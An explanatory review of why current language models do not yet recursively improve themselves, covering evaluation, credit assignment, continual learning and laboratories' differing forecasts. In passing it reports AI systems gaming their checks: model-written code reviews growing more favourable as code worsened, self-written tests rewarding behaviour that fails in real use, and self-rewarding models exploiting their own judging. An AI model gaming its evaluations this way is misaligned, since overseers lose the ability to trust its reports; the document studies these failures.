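# Obstacles to recursive self-improvement in current language models: evaluation, credit assignment and lasting change

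## What recursive self-improvement requires

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves both itself and the procedure that produces its later improvements. The second is harder. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself does only the first, because it keeps learning in the way its programmers chose. A recursively self-improving program would also find better ways of learning, and use those to find better ones still. Current language models do not do this unaided. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes one leading laboratory where models reportedly write most of the new code but people still choose the research directions. Three technical obstacles stand in the way: judging whether a change is an improvement, finding which step or change caused a gain, and keeping the change without damaging other abilities.

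Interest in the second condition goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

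In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. If people built the first such machine, it is at most the best machine that people can build. Because it designs better than they do, it can build something better than that, and hence better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of motive or deliberate prevention could stop a machine from using this capacity, and he assumes for the sake of argument that any two systems can be ranked by intelligence. The argument concerns capacity and does not cover how a designer would recognise a better design, which is a good part of the difficulty with language models.

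### How a language model is made, and why it stops changing

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, a program runs the network on an enormous collection of text, compares its prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers.

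Reinforcement learning can train a model without ready-made answers. The model writes its own attempts, an evaluator scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. An evaluator is anything that scores a candidate answer or change, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a reward model trained to predict human ratings, another language model, or a person. Evaluators that check correctness by a fixed rule, as proof checkers and test suites do, are called verifiers. Gains in ability increasingly come from the stages after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international report of that name.

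Once a provider releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed. The usual explanation is the cost of retraining. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes full retraining as too expensive for frequent updates. Providers update models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), rather than after each conversation. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) attributes the main cost to validation instead. A released model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply only to the exact weights that were evaluated. Any change to the weights makes these records out of date, and that cost would remain even if training were free.

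A model in use works from its weights and its context window, the text it can take in at one time. It can learn a good deal from the context window, such as the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

A harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory files and control code that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. Nobody can edit a model's weights by hand, but the harness is mostly readable text and code, so an agent with permission to write files can rewrite its own. A lasting change can be made in either the weights or the harness, and most current work on self-modifying agents changes the harness because that is cheaper and easier to undo.

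### Three things called self-improvement

Researchers use "self-improvement" for at least three different achievements, and a result about one of them is often no evidence about the others.

In the mildest form of self-improvement, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. The answer may be better, but the model and its harness haven't changed, so the next task starts from the same place. In a stronger form, the system itself changes so that later tasks go better, as when an agent writes a new instruction into its permanent prompt or a training run changes its weights. Chen and colleagues sort methods by how long their effects last, from revised answers that last only for the episode to harness changes that accumulate indefinitely. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey describe methods that improve a system against a fixed outside standard.

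The third achievement is a better improvement procedure, meaning a better version of whatever proposes, tests and adopts the changes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, give a homely example of what goes wrong without it. Their agents learn by editing a "skill", a text file of instructions for a kind of task. An agent with a fixed way of diagnosing failures treats a misread table and a faulty calculation alike, and if the diagnosis leads to the wrong fix, nothing in the loop can correct the diagnosis. They define a separate quantity for this. Take a skill *s* and an improvement policy *m*, let the policy produce *K* edited versions of the skill, and average the gains:

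P(*m* | *s*) = expected value of (1/*K*) × Σ [score(edited version *k*) − score(*s*)]

The score of *s* measures how good the agent is now, while P measures how fast it is improving. A skill may score well today and still produce weak descendants. In the paper's experiments with one frozen model, revising the improvement policy as well as the skill gave higher test accuracy than revising the skill alone, by 6.38 and 8.05 points on two question-answering benchmarks and by 1.92 points on a third benchmark where the model already scored near the ceiling. The recursion is deliberately limited to one level.

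### Policy, learning choices and the function that revises them

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the most careful formal version of these distinctions. They describe a system with three parts. The policy *h* is whatever does the tasks: the model together with its working prompts, memory and tools. The learning choices *B*, which they call the inductive bias, determine how experience changes the policy, and include the training objective, the optimiser and the rules for selecting data. The function *U* revises *B*. One cycle of improvement then looks like this:

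hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ; hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

In the first line, the learning process *A*, under the current choices *B*, turns the old policy and new experience *E* into a new policy. In the second line, *U* takes the current choices, the new policy, and feedback *F* on performance and earlier attempts at improvement. It returns new choices and a new version of itself. Because *U* appears on both sides, the system doesn't need a fourth function to revise *U*, a fifth to revise the fourth, and so on.

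A component's job determines where it belongs. A prompt that tells an agent how to carry out a task is part of *h*, but a prompt of the same length and format is part of *B* if it is used to choose training examples. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches (proposed code changes) without testing them. All three have the same task, budget and external criteria for accepting a change.

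The first variant identifies the habit and adds a line to its prompt telling it to run the tests before submitting. It tries the new prompt on held-out tasks, which were not used to write it, and keeps it. This changes only *h*. The second variant also identifies the habit, but it edits the rule that selects its training data so that more of the examples show a missed test and its correction. The rule passes a trial training run and is used in later training. This changes *B* but not *U*, which proposed the new rule from a simple count of failures.

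In the third variant, the agent replaces the direct adjustment from failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. It tests this new procedure by running trial improvement cycles and examining the resulting policies. If the procedure passes, the agent uses it to revise its selection rules from then on. This changes *U*, so of the three agents, only this one is recursive by Pu and colleagues' definition.

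The second variant did change how it will learn, so it would qualify under looser definitions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires only that a retained change affect how the next improvement comes about, which a new data rule does. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) includes any repeated process by which a system improves its own future performance, so the first variant would qualify too. But Good's argument needs the stricter reading, because with *U* fixed, a system can find only the better learning rules that its original search method can reach. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls improvement inside a fixed framework "weak" and expects diminishing returns from it; "strong" improvement increases the capacity to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adopts his classification, concludes that no deployed system has convincingly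 reached the strong kind.

Another disagreement concerns the acceptance criteria. In all three variants, people set the criteria and the agent cannot change them. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also alter the criteria, leaving no fixed standard. Such systems are more radical and much harder to assess, since a rising score may mean only that the criteria have become easier to meet. Recursion does not require this, because a system can repeatedly revise how it searches for improvements while an outside test stays fixed.

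### From proof to testing

On paper, there is a design that meets the strict definition in full. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, on condition that it first proves the rewrite useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It also carries a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known of its environment, and its utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

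u = E [ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

where *r* is the reward at each step and *T* the end of the machine's lifetime. The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof, until it proves one particular kind of theorem: that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Then the rewrite runs. It may replace the proof searcher itself, so the improvement procedure is as open to change as everything else.

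If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof must account for that possibility when comparing a rewrite with leaving the code alone, so the machine does not accept a small gain at the expense of a larger one. Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite the machine does make is, in this sense, globally optimal relative to its axioms and resources.

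The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some will always be out of reach, because any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, many other proofs would take too much time or memory. Language models present an earlier problem, because nobody can write down axioms from which it follows that a given change to the training data will make a model better at debugging. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes coding agents that edit their own harness, regards such proofs as impossible in practice for most changes. Even an extra testing tool can confuse an agent if the tool was tuned for another setup.

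Present systems therefore test a change by running the modified agent on a benchmark, and keep it if the results are good enough. This makes self-improvement practicable but gives up much of what Schmidhuber's theorem establishes, which is that making the rewrite is better than not making it, judged by the whole utility function over the machine's remaining life. A benchmark run covers only some tasks on one occasion, and the score may have gone up for any of several reasons.

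### One cycle, and where it can fail

Pu and colleagues divide the improvement cycle into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, testing it and keeping it. The earlier example of a coding agent that submits untested patches can also illustrate this cycle.

To improve itself, an agent must first diagnose its failures, which requires credit assignment, or establishing which steps, data or changes caused a result. Given the log of a failed attempt, perhaps hundreds of actions long, the agent has to work out whether it failed because it skipped the tests, or because it misread the request at the start and would have failed anyway. Pu and colleagues point to evidence that judgements about individual steps may not identify the actions that affected the outcome. An agent with a wrong diagnosis can still make a sensible-looking edit, but the edit will address a fault that didn't cause the failure.

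Errors matter less at the proposal stage, because a bad proposal does little harm if the test catches it. But a search for high scores will also turn up changes that raise the score without fixing the weakness, and the evaluator has to catch these. Evaluators have a mixed record. Pu and colleagues describe model-written code reviews that became more favourable while the code got worse, and self-written tests that rewarded behaviour which failed in real use. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds that earlier systems accept a rewrite based on either the model's own judgement of its usefulness or an improvement in one aggregate number. The model's judgement depends on the ability in question, and an aggregate number can hide a loss on some tasks behind a gain on others.

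Credit assignment is also a problem when the score rises, because the agent may have changed two things at once or made more attempts than before. With enough attempts, even an unchanged agent will produce a better best result. Pu and colleagues cite evolving agents whose advantage over simple search can disappear once both receive comparable feedback and computation.

The remaining difficulty is making improvements last. Changing the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Changing the harness can also cause problems. New skills can make it harder to retrieve the right old one, and an agent may store a useful instruction but later fail to consult or follow it. Tests done on the day of the change will miss many of these problems.

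All of this is harder when the system revises *U*. Testing whether a new improvement procedure is better requires running whole cycles under both the old and new procedures, from the same starting system and with the same total budget, and comparing the resulting improvements. The diagnoses and tests within each cycle can be wrong, and their errors affect the comparison. Accepting a bad *U* by mistake also does more damage than accepting a bad patch, because the patch affects the tasks it touches, while *U* chooses later changes. One response is to keep *U* fixed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* takes this approach with Recuris, a system that traces each failure to one of four memory components, edits only that component, and accepts the edit only if it repairs the diagnosed tasks without losses on held-out ones. This care is practical partly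 because both the model and the improvement procedure are fixed.

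## Three views of how serious the obstacles are

People who work on language models disagree more about how serious the three obstacles are than about whether they exist. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, mostly treat the obstacles as engineering problems that a well-organised laboratory can already work around. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects friction to offset much of what AI systems contribute to their own development, and Chen and colleagues find that gains depend heavily on outside feedback. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think current models lack the necessary ability to learn durably from experience.

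### The laboratory as the system that improves

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. In the route it describes, each released model stays frozen and engineers use it to write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next one, so no model has to rewrite itself.

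OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the process more fully. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that work into a core training run. Coding agents now help with much of this, but people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or deploy a system.

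A laboratory that works like this can get around each obstacle. It judges changes with held-out tests and human reviewers, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's opinion of its own work. It can check whether a change caused a gain by training two versions that differ only in that change, if it has enough computing power. It can keep the gain by training a new model on the old and new material together and testing the result as a whole, rather than updating a live network bit by bit. In Pu and colleagues' notation, the laboratory, including its people and models, is *U*, the function that revises how learning happens.

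The obvious weak point in the argument is its reliance on people to choose experiments. If progress depends mainly on choosing the right ones, an assistant that only carries them out may add little. Anthropic answers that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers make systems bigger, fix what breaks and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, it would let each researcher direct far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks Claude may learn to choose them well, as models eventually did with explaining jokes after failing at it for a time.

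Anthropic says that even the cautious version of this argument implies "compounding acceleration". It does imply acceleration, but the compounding is doubtful while people remain one of the steps. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself cites, gives the limit. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

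S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster, and the remaining 20% takes up 71% of the time. Even if the agents were instant, the speedup could not exceed fivefold. Anthropic imagines direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, and at 5% the limit would be twentyfold. That would be an enormous speedup, but the pace of research would then level off unless the human share kept shrinking. At Anthropic, human code review already became a bottleneck once agents were writing more of the code. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort, and names computing power as another limit.

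Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a modest estimate in *We are near the end of the exponential*, his February 2026 interview with Patel. He said coding models were providing a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. At 20%, a year's work takes ten months. In March, the median respondent to a poll of Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold increase in their own output, a figure Anthropic considers somewhat too high. Both estimates could be roughly right because, by Amdahl's formula, making 22% of the work four times faster raises the overall pace by 20%.

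Patel objected that the leading companies change places every few months. If the best coding model helped its owner build the next model, the owner should pull ahead and stay there. Amodei replied that a 5% advantage had been too small to notice, and that several rivals also have coding models or use Anthropic's. This answer is reasonable for early 2026 but becomes harder to defend as the speed-up grows. Amodei expects the speed-up to snowball as the laboratory gradually removes whatever still prevents it from closing the loop. If he is right, either one company's lead should lengthen or the whole group should visibly speed up.

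By September, Amodei was worried because he thought the acceleration had begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes him as writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes clear that he did not mean it was already fully autonomous. In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the sequel, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would be pointless if new models contributed nothing to their successors,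 so Amodei evidently believes that they do, but the wait doesn't show how much they contribute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is even more confident. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he reports a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, based on internal results that he does not describe. Like Amodei, he treats this as a reason for caution. Both men run research at companies that sell the tools in question.

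Pachocki also writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than abilities that are hard to quantify, which weakens his own side's case. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely mainly because every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve. But if measurable abilities improve fastest, those curves overstate progress in other abilities, including the judgement that research needs. Anthropic concedes that more data and computing may not turn a competent researcher into a great one, and that the field would then need a new idea, such as a successor to the Transformer.

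### Friction that grows with the work

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts a good deal of this. He expects a year or more of rapid progress at the leading laboratories and thinks coding assistants have brought formidable technical problems within reach. But he doubts that the improvement will be recursive. He argues that recursion requires models to keep producing better models, each generation to bring bigger improvements than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He thinks friction breaks down all three assumptions, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

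The requirement of no lost efficiency is stricter than it needs to be. A simple model shows why. Suppose that without friction each generation's gain *g* would be *a* times the gain before it, and that friction removes a fraction *f*:

gₙ₊₁ = a(1 − f) gₙ

With *a* = 1.5 and *f* = 0.2, each gain is 1.2 times the last, so improvement compounds. With *f* = 0.4, the factor is 0.9 and the gains shrink. Progress is linear only if the factor stays at 1, which here requires *f* to be exactly one third. Unless friction grows with the gains, Lambert's forecast of linear progress would be right only by luck.

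Lambert thinks that loss and repetition grow as a laboratory applies more computing power and agents to a problem. For general support, he cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each further step gets harder as science comes closer to understanding intelligence. Allen's evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI research, because patent rates reflect the work of human inventors, while a laboratory can run more copies of a good model as soon as it has the computers.

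Lambert's examples from model training are better. He begins with the research that agents can automate, which he considers too narrow. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recently released autoresearch, a tool that lets agents run training experiments to lower a model's test loss. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text held back from training. Agents can make progress on a single number like this, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people, and Lambert says nobody knows how much economic value further reductions will bring.

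Reinforcement learning is closer to the target, because the environment that trains a skill can usually also test it. But he argues that a model that gets better at some things is still far from one that gets better at designing experiments and building models. The best researchers make many ideas work together, while the early benchmarks for automated research reward agents for raising a single metric.

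Lambert also says that over 90% of the challenge of good post-training, the stages after pretraining, is getting the last 1–3% of performance without harming the model on other tasks. The 90% is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement. If it is about right, agents could quickly raise their scores on a post-training benchmark while improving a finished model much less, because the benchmark would mostly reward the easy part. Lambert expects scores on PostTrainBench, one such benchmark, to become distorted very quickly.

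Chen and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the research literature. They rank evaluators from strongest to weakest, from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger. Self-training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades elsewhere. Automated research systems write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, and models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judging.

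Almost every new system for revising outputs in the survey bases its criticism on an external check, such as running the code, searching for documents or calling a solver. Chen and colleagues describe this as a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability. Revision without such a check can also improve the wrong qualities. They cite a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, in which revising a draft mostly improved its fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently.

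Some of the pattern may come from how gains are measured. A strong verifier makes gains easier to demonstrate as well as achieve, so subjects without one would show fewer convincing gains even if models improved just as much in them. The survey also covers work inside leading laboratories, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their best evidence, only through what those laboratories publish. It uses Anthropic's essay to frame the discussion rather than as evidence.

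Chen and colleagues' most useful contribution to the argument with the laboratories is to divide research taste into two parts. Anthropic discusses the choice of research direction as a single remaining skill, which models may or may not acquire. For Chen and colleagues, part of it is a verification problem, such as judging whether an idea has worked, and better evaluators would help with that. The other part is choosing what deserves evaluation. A stronger verifier does not help with that choice, so a laboratory could automate most of the judging and still depend on people to make it.

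### A missing ability to learn from experience

Patel based his position on his own use of the models. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce the show. He found it hard to get normal humanlike labour out of the models because they lacked some fundamental capabilities, and he rejected the idea that big companies had failed to transform their work because their managers were too stodgy. The most important missing capability was continual learning, which means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping what was learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article, reports that he called its absence a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later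 agreed with him.

Patel illustrates his complaint with an example from his own work. In February he told Amodei that a model asked to pick the best clips from a transcript might do a seven-out-of-ten job. A new human editor might do no better at first, but over six months would learn what Patel and the audience like. Patel has found no comparable way to help the model improve.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also argued from what the laboratories were buying. A supply chain of companies was building reinforcement-learning environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this approach would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close, since such a learner could pick up these skills on the job. The purchases are weak evidence of what the laboratories believe, because a company can pay for training that is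 useful this year whatever it expects two years later.

Many agents already keep notes between sessions, but in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel argues that notes cannot be enough. He imagines a student who has never played the saxophone trying it once, writing down what she learned and leaving. The next beginner reads the notes, tries the instrument and adds to them. In his view, however long the line of students, no text they could write would let the next one play well at the first attempt. At some point the experience has to go into a brain, and he expects the same to hold for many skills that AI systems will need at work.

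Sutton's objection to how laboratories train models is more fundamental. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep correcting the approximation. By this reasoning, a frozen model falls behind however well it was trained. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He is much more optimistic about catastrophic forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he and Javed have worked on.

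Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a higher standard. He told Transformer that a system with humanlike learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and learn new material without overwriting the old. People currently prepare the data. Liu thought Nested Learning, a Google design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, probably just made the model forget a little less. He also warned that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake, which means better memory could make credit assignment harder.

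Nobody in this group thinks the gap is permanent. Karpathy expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, but he told interviewers that it was only "three or four or five" big papers away. Patel's August 2026 essay is mostly about what follows once continual learning works. He argues that a widely used model would improve from millions of sessions, and that the best model would attract the most demanding work and improve further from that experience. So he predicts that improvement will start later than Lambert expects but compound faster.

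Some obstacles would remain even then. Patel notes that combining what many separately updated copies have learned may be harder than updating one customer's copy. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive to run. By his rough calculation, DeepSeek V3, an open model, uses its hardware efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once from the same weights. A large firm might produce that much traffic, but an individual with a private copy might need a hundred times as much computing for the same work.

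### Whether continual learning is necessary

In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In February Amodei told Patel he still saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but he also argued that continual learning might not be needed.

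Amodei says models already learn in two ways. Pretraining and reinforcement learning give them far broader knowledge than any person has, and the context window lets them adapt to a particular job. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He thinks these two kinds of learning may be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he says he is not sure.

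Amodei's main evidence is coding. Anthropic has engineers who no longer write any code, and he rarely hears them complain that the model lacks a year's familiarity with the company. Patel answered that a codebase is a kind of external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own point. If a model can learn by reading the codebase what a new employee would need six months to pick up, then having the code in the context window has replaced learning on the job.

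Amodei's argument is the stronger one for coding, but it does not carry over to jobs where nobody has written the important things down, which is the gap the saxophone story is meant to show. The story's comparison is a little unfair, because every student starts from nothing, while a language model starts with an enormous range of skills and might need only a few pages of notes to adapt them. The story does show that some skills can't be passed on through text, but it leaves open how many of the skills used in AI research are like that.

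AI development is closer to coding than to playing the saxophone, because code, experiment logs and test results are all text. A model with a long context and good notes is therefore better suited to a laboratory than to Patel's editing room. But researchers also judge which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and they don't write down much of what guides them. Anthropic lists these judgements among the things people still do better than models. Chen and colleagues mention a related problem, "scientific amnesia", in which automated research gets better results from one campaign to the next without building up any knowledge of method.

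OpenAI's Pachocki rejects the idea that continual learning is a separate problem. In a spring 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he agreed that it was the goal but was "a little confused" by the new laboratories starting up to pursue it. In his view, the excitement about GPT models since GPT-3 has always been about their ability to learn in context, which reinforcement learning teaches them to do more efficiently. He expects some new ideas as well, but thinks many of the improvements will come simply from scale.

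Pachocki and Patel are partly using one term for two things. What a model learns in context disappears with the context, and Patel wants learning that lasts for months. The two would be equivalent if a context window could hold months of work. Patel raised this possibility with Amodei, mentioning windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens. Patel also pointed out that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly that range since, and that users find models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts, and their hardware has to hold the stored results for all the earlier text. He did not say what a window of that size would cost to run.

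Amodei gave a more substantial reply to the argument about training environments. Patel had argued, hesitantly attributing the point to Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need special environments to learn Excel. Amodei compared the environments to the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. He said laboratories now add environments for the same reason, to give the model enough breadth to generalise rather than to cover every skill in turn.

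If that works, a humanlike learner could be close despite the purchases Patel points to. Amodei says models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements in the interview. He still has some doubt about whether models will manage hard-to-verify tasks within ten years, and his examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery and writing a novel. Chen and colleagues also find the weakest results on tasks that are hard to verify.

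Lambert sides with the laboratories in this dispute. He called continual learning the ultimate "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle clever people cannot resist, and expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. A breakthrough in continual learning would therefore not refute his case against recursion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, makes the narrower claim that models could transform the world without continual learning. That may well be true, but it does not settle the question of recursion, since a technology can be worth trillions of dollars without being able to improve itself.

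How serious the obstacle is for recursion depends a good deal on how quickly lessons need to reach the weights. A laboratory can already use what it learned from one model to train the next, which amounts to continual learning with a delay of months and with people choosing the lessons. That is far too slow for Patel's editor, who needs to remember last week's corrections, but it may be fast enough for AI development, where training runs take a long time.

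### What each view predicts

The disagreement comes from different expectations on five points. The entries on credit assignment are inferences from the arguments above, because most of these writers say little about it directly.

| Disputed point | The obstacles are engineering problems | Friction and outside feedback set the limit | A necessary part is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can models judge their own work? | Increasingly, and perhaps including research taste. People and held-out tests cover the gap until then. | Well where a proof checker or test suite exists, poorly where the model has only its own opinion. | Not across a whole job, until models can learn from the results of their own actions. |
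| Can developers measure the gains? | Well enough to steer by, though human review becomes a bottleneck. | Single metrics will rise faster than the usefulness of the finished model. | Tests of separate tasks will overstate ability at jobs that people take months to learn. |
| Can they tell what caused a gain? | Yes, by running more experiments and running them faster. | Less and less easily, as more ideas have to work together. | Only with people preparing the data, until systems can learn from raw experience. |
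| Will improvements last? | Yes, through retraining, longer contexts and written notes. | Often, but the last few percent will be hard to gain without damage elsewhere. | Only partly. Some skills cannot pass through notes and have to change the weights. |
| Will improvements compound? | Yes, as AI systems take over more of the development process. | Weakly. Progress will be closer to a straight line than to an exponential. | Only to a limited extent at first, then quickly once continual learning works. |

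## Whether a model can judge its own work well enough to learn from it

Self-training means updating a model's weights on outputs that the model itself produced or selected. It helps only if something favours the good outputs over the bad ones. A model trained on a representative sample of its own answers would learn to keep giving the same mixture of right and wrong ones. When no proof checker, test suite or person picks out the good outputs, the model has to do it, and the answers it approves must be right more often than its answers overall.

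A model can judge its own work well enough to learn from it because many tasks are easier to check than to do. For example, solving a sudoku takes search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure a model's advantage as a judge by how much its answers improve when its own judgement filters them. Write J(*f*) for the average true score of model *f*'s answers, such as the share that are correct. A judge *g* scores each answer *y* to a question *x*, and a rule *w* turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Filtering changes the probability of each answer to

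*f*′(*y* | *x*) ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*g*'s score for *y*)

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting gain:

gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f*′) − J(*f*)

In self-training, *f* and *g* are the same model. The model is then trained to give the filtered answers at the first attempt. If imperfect copying lowers performance by at most ε, the new model is better than the old one by at least the gap minus ε.

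Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, and a program samples 100 of its answers. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers (its hit rate) and 30% of the wrong ones (its false-alarm rate). That leaves 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 82% (54/66), a gap of 22 points. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is three here.

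If 30 of the 40 wrong answers come from one formula that both the model and the judge misremember, the judge accepts those answers as readily as right ones. It still accepts only 30% of the other ten. It therefore keeps 54 right answers and 30 wrong ones, of which 27 use the bad formula and 3 contain other mistakes. Accuracy is 54/84, or 64%, only four points higher than before filtering. The bad formula now accounts for 32% of the kept answers, up from 30% of the original ones, so training on them would make that mistake slightly more common even as overall accuracy rose. A developer who had measured the judge's false-alarm rate on some other model's mistakes might have expected 82% accuracy.

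Song and colleagues measured gaps in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families by drawing 128 answers to each question and having the same model score them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every judging method. Larger models had larger relative gaps, which divide the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. With some judging methods, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute.

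On trivia questions, by contrast, filtering improved no Qwen-2 model by as much as one point, although the 72B model answered 41% of them correctly. A model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved only 9%, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, apparently because they could not check the puzzles well, even though checking a sudoku is far easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but very little sudoku.

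Their cross-tests are more troubling for recursive self-improvement. When they kept the judge fixed and made the generator stronger, the gap shrank, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A system that improves its answers therefore has to improve its judgement too, or it can no longer learn from judging its own work. In repeated self-training on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

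### Sharpening what the model already rates highly

One objection in principle to self-training without outside feedback comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that training on a model's own outputs cannot create information that the model did not already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this and argue that the gain from self-training is computational. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The model may therefore rate a good answer highly and still rarely produce it.

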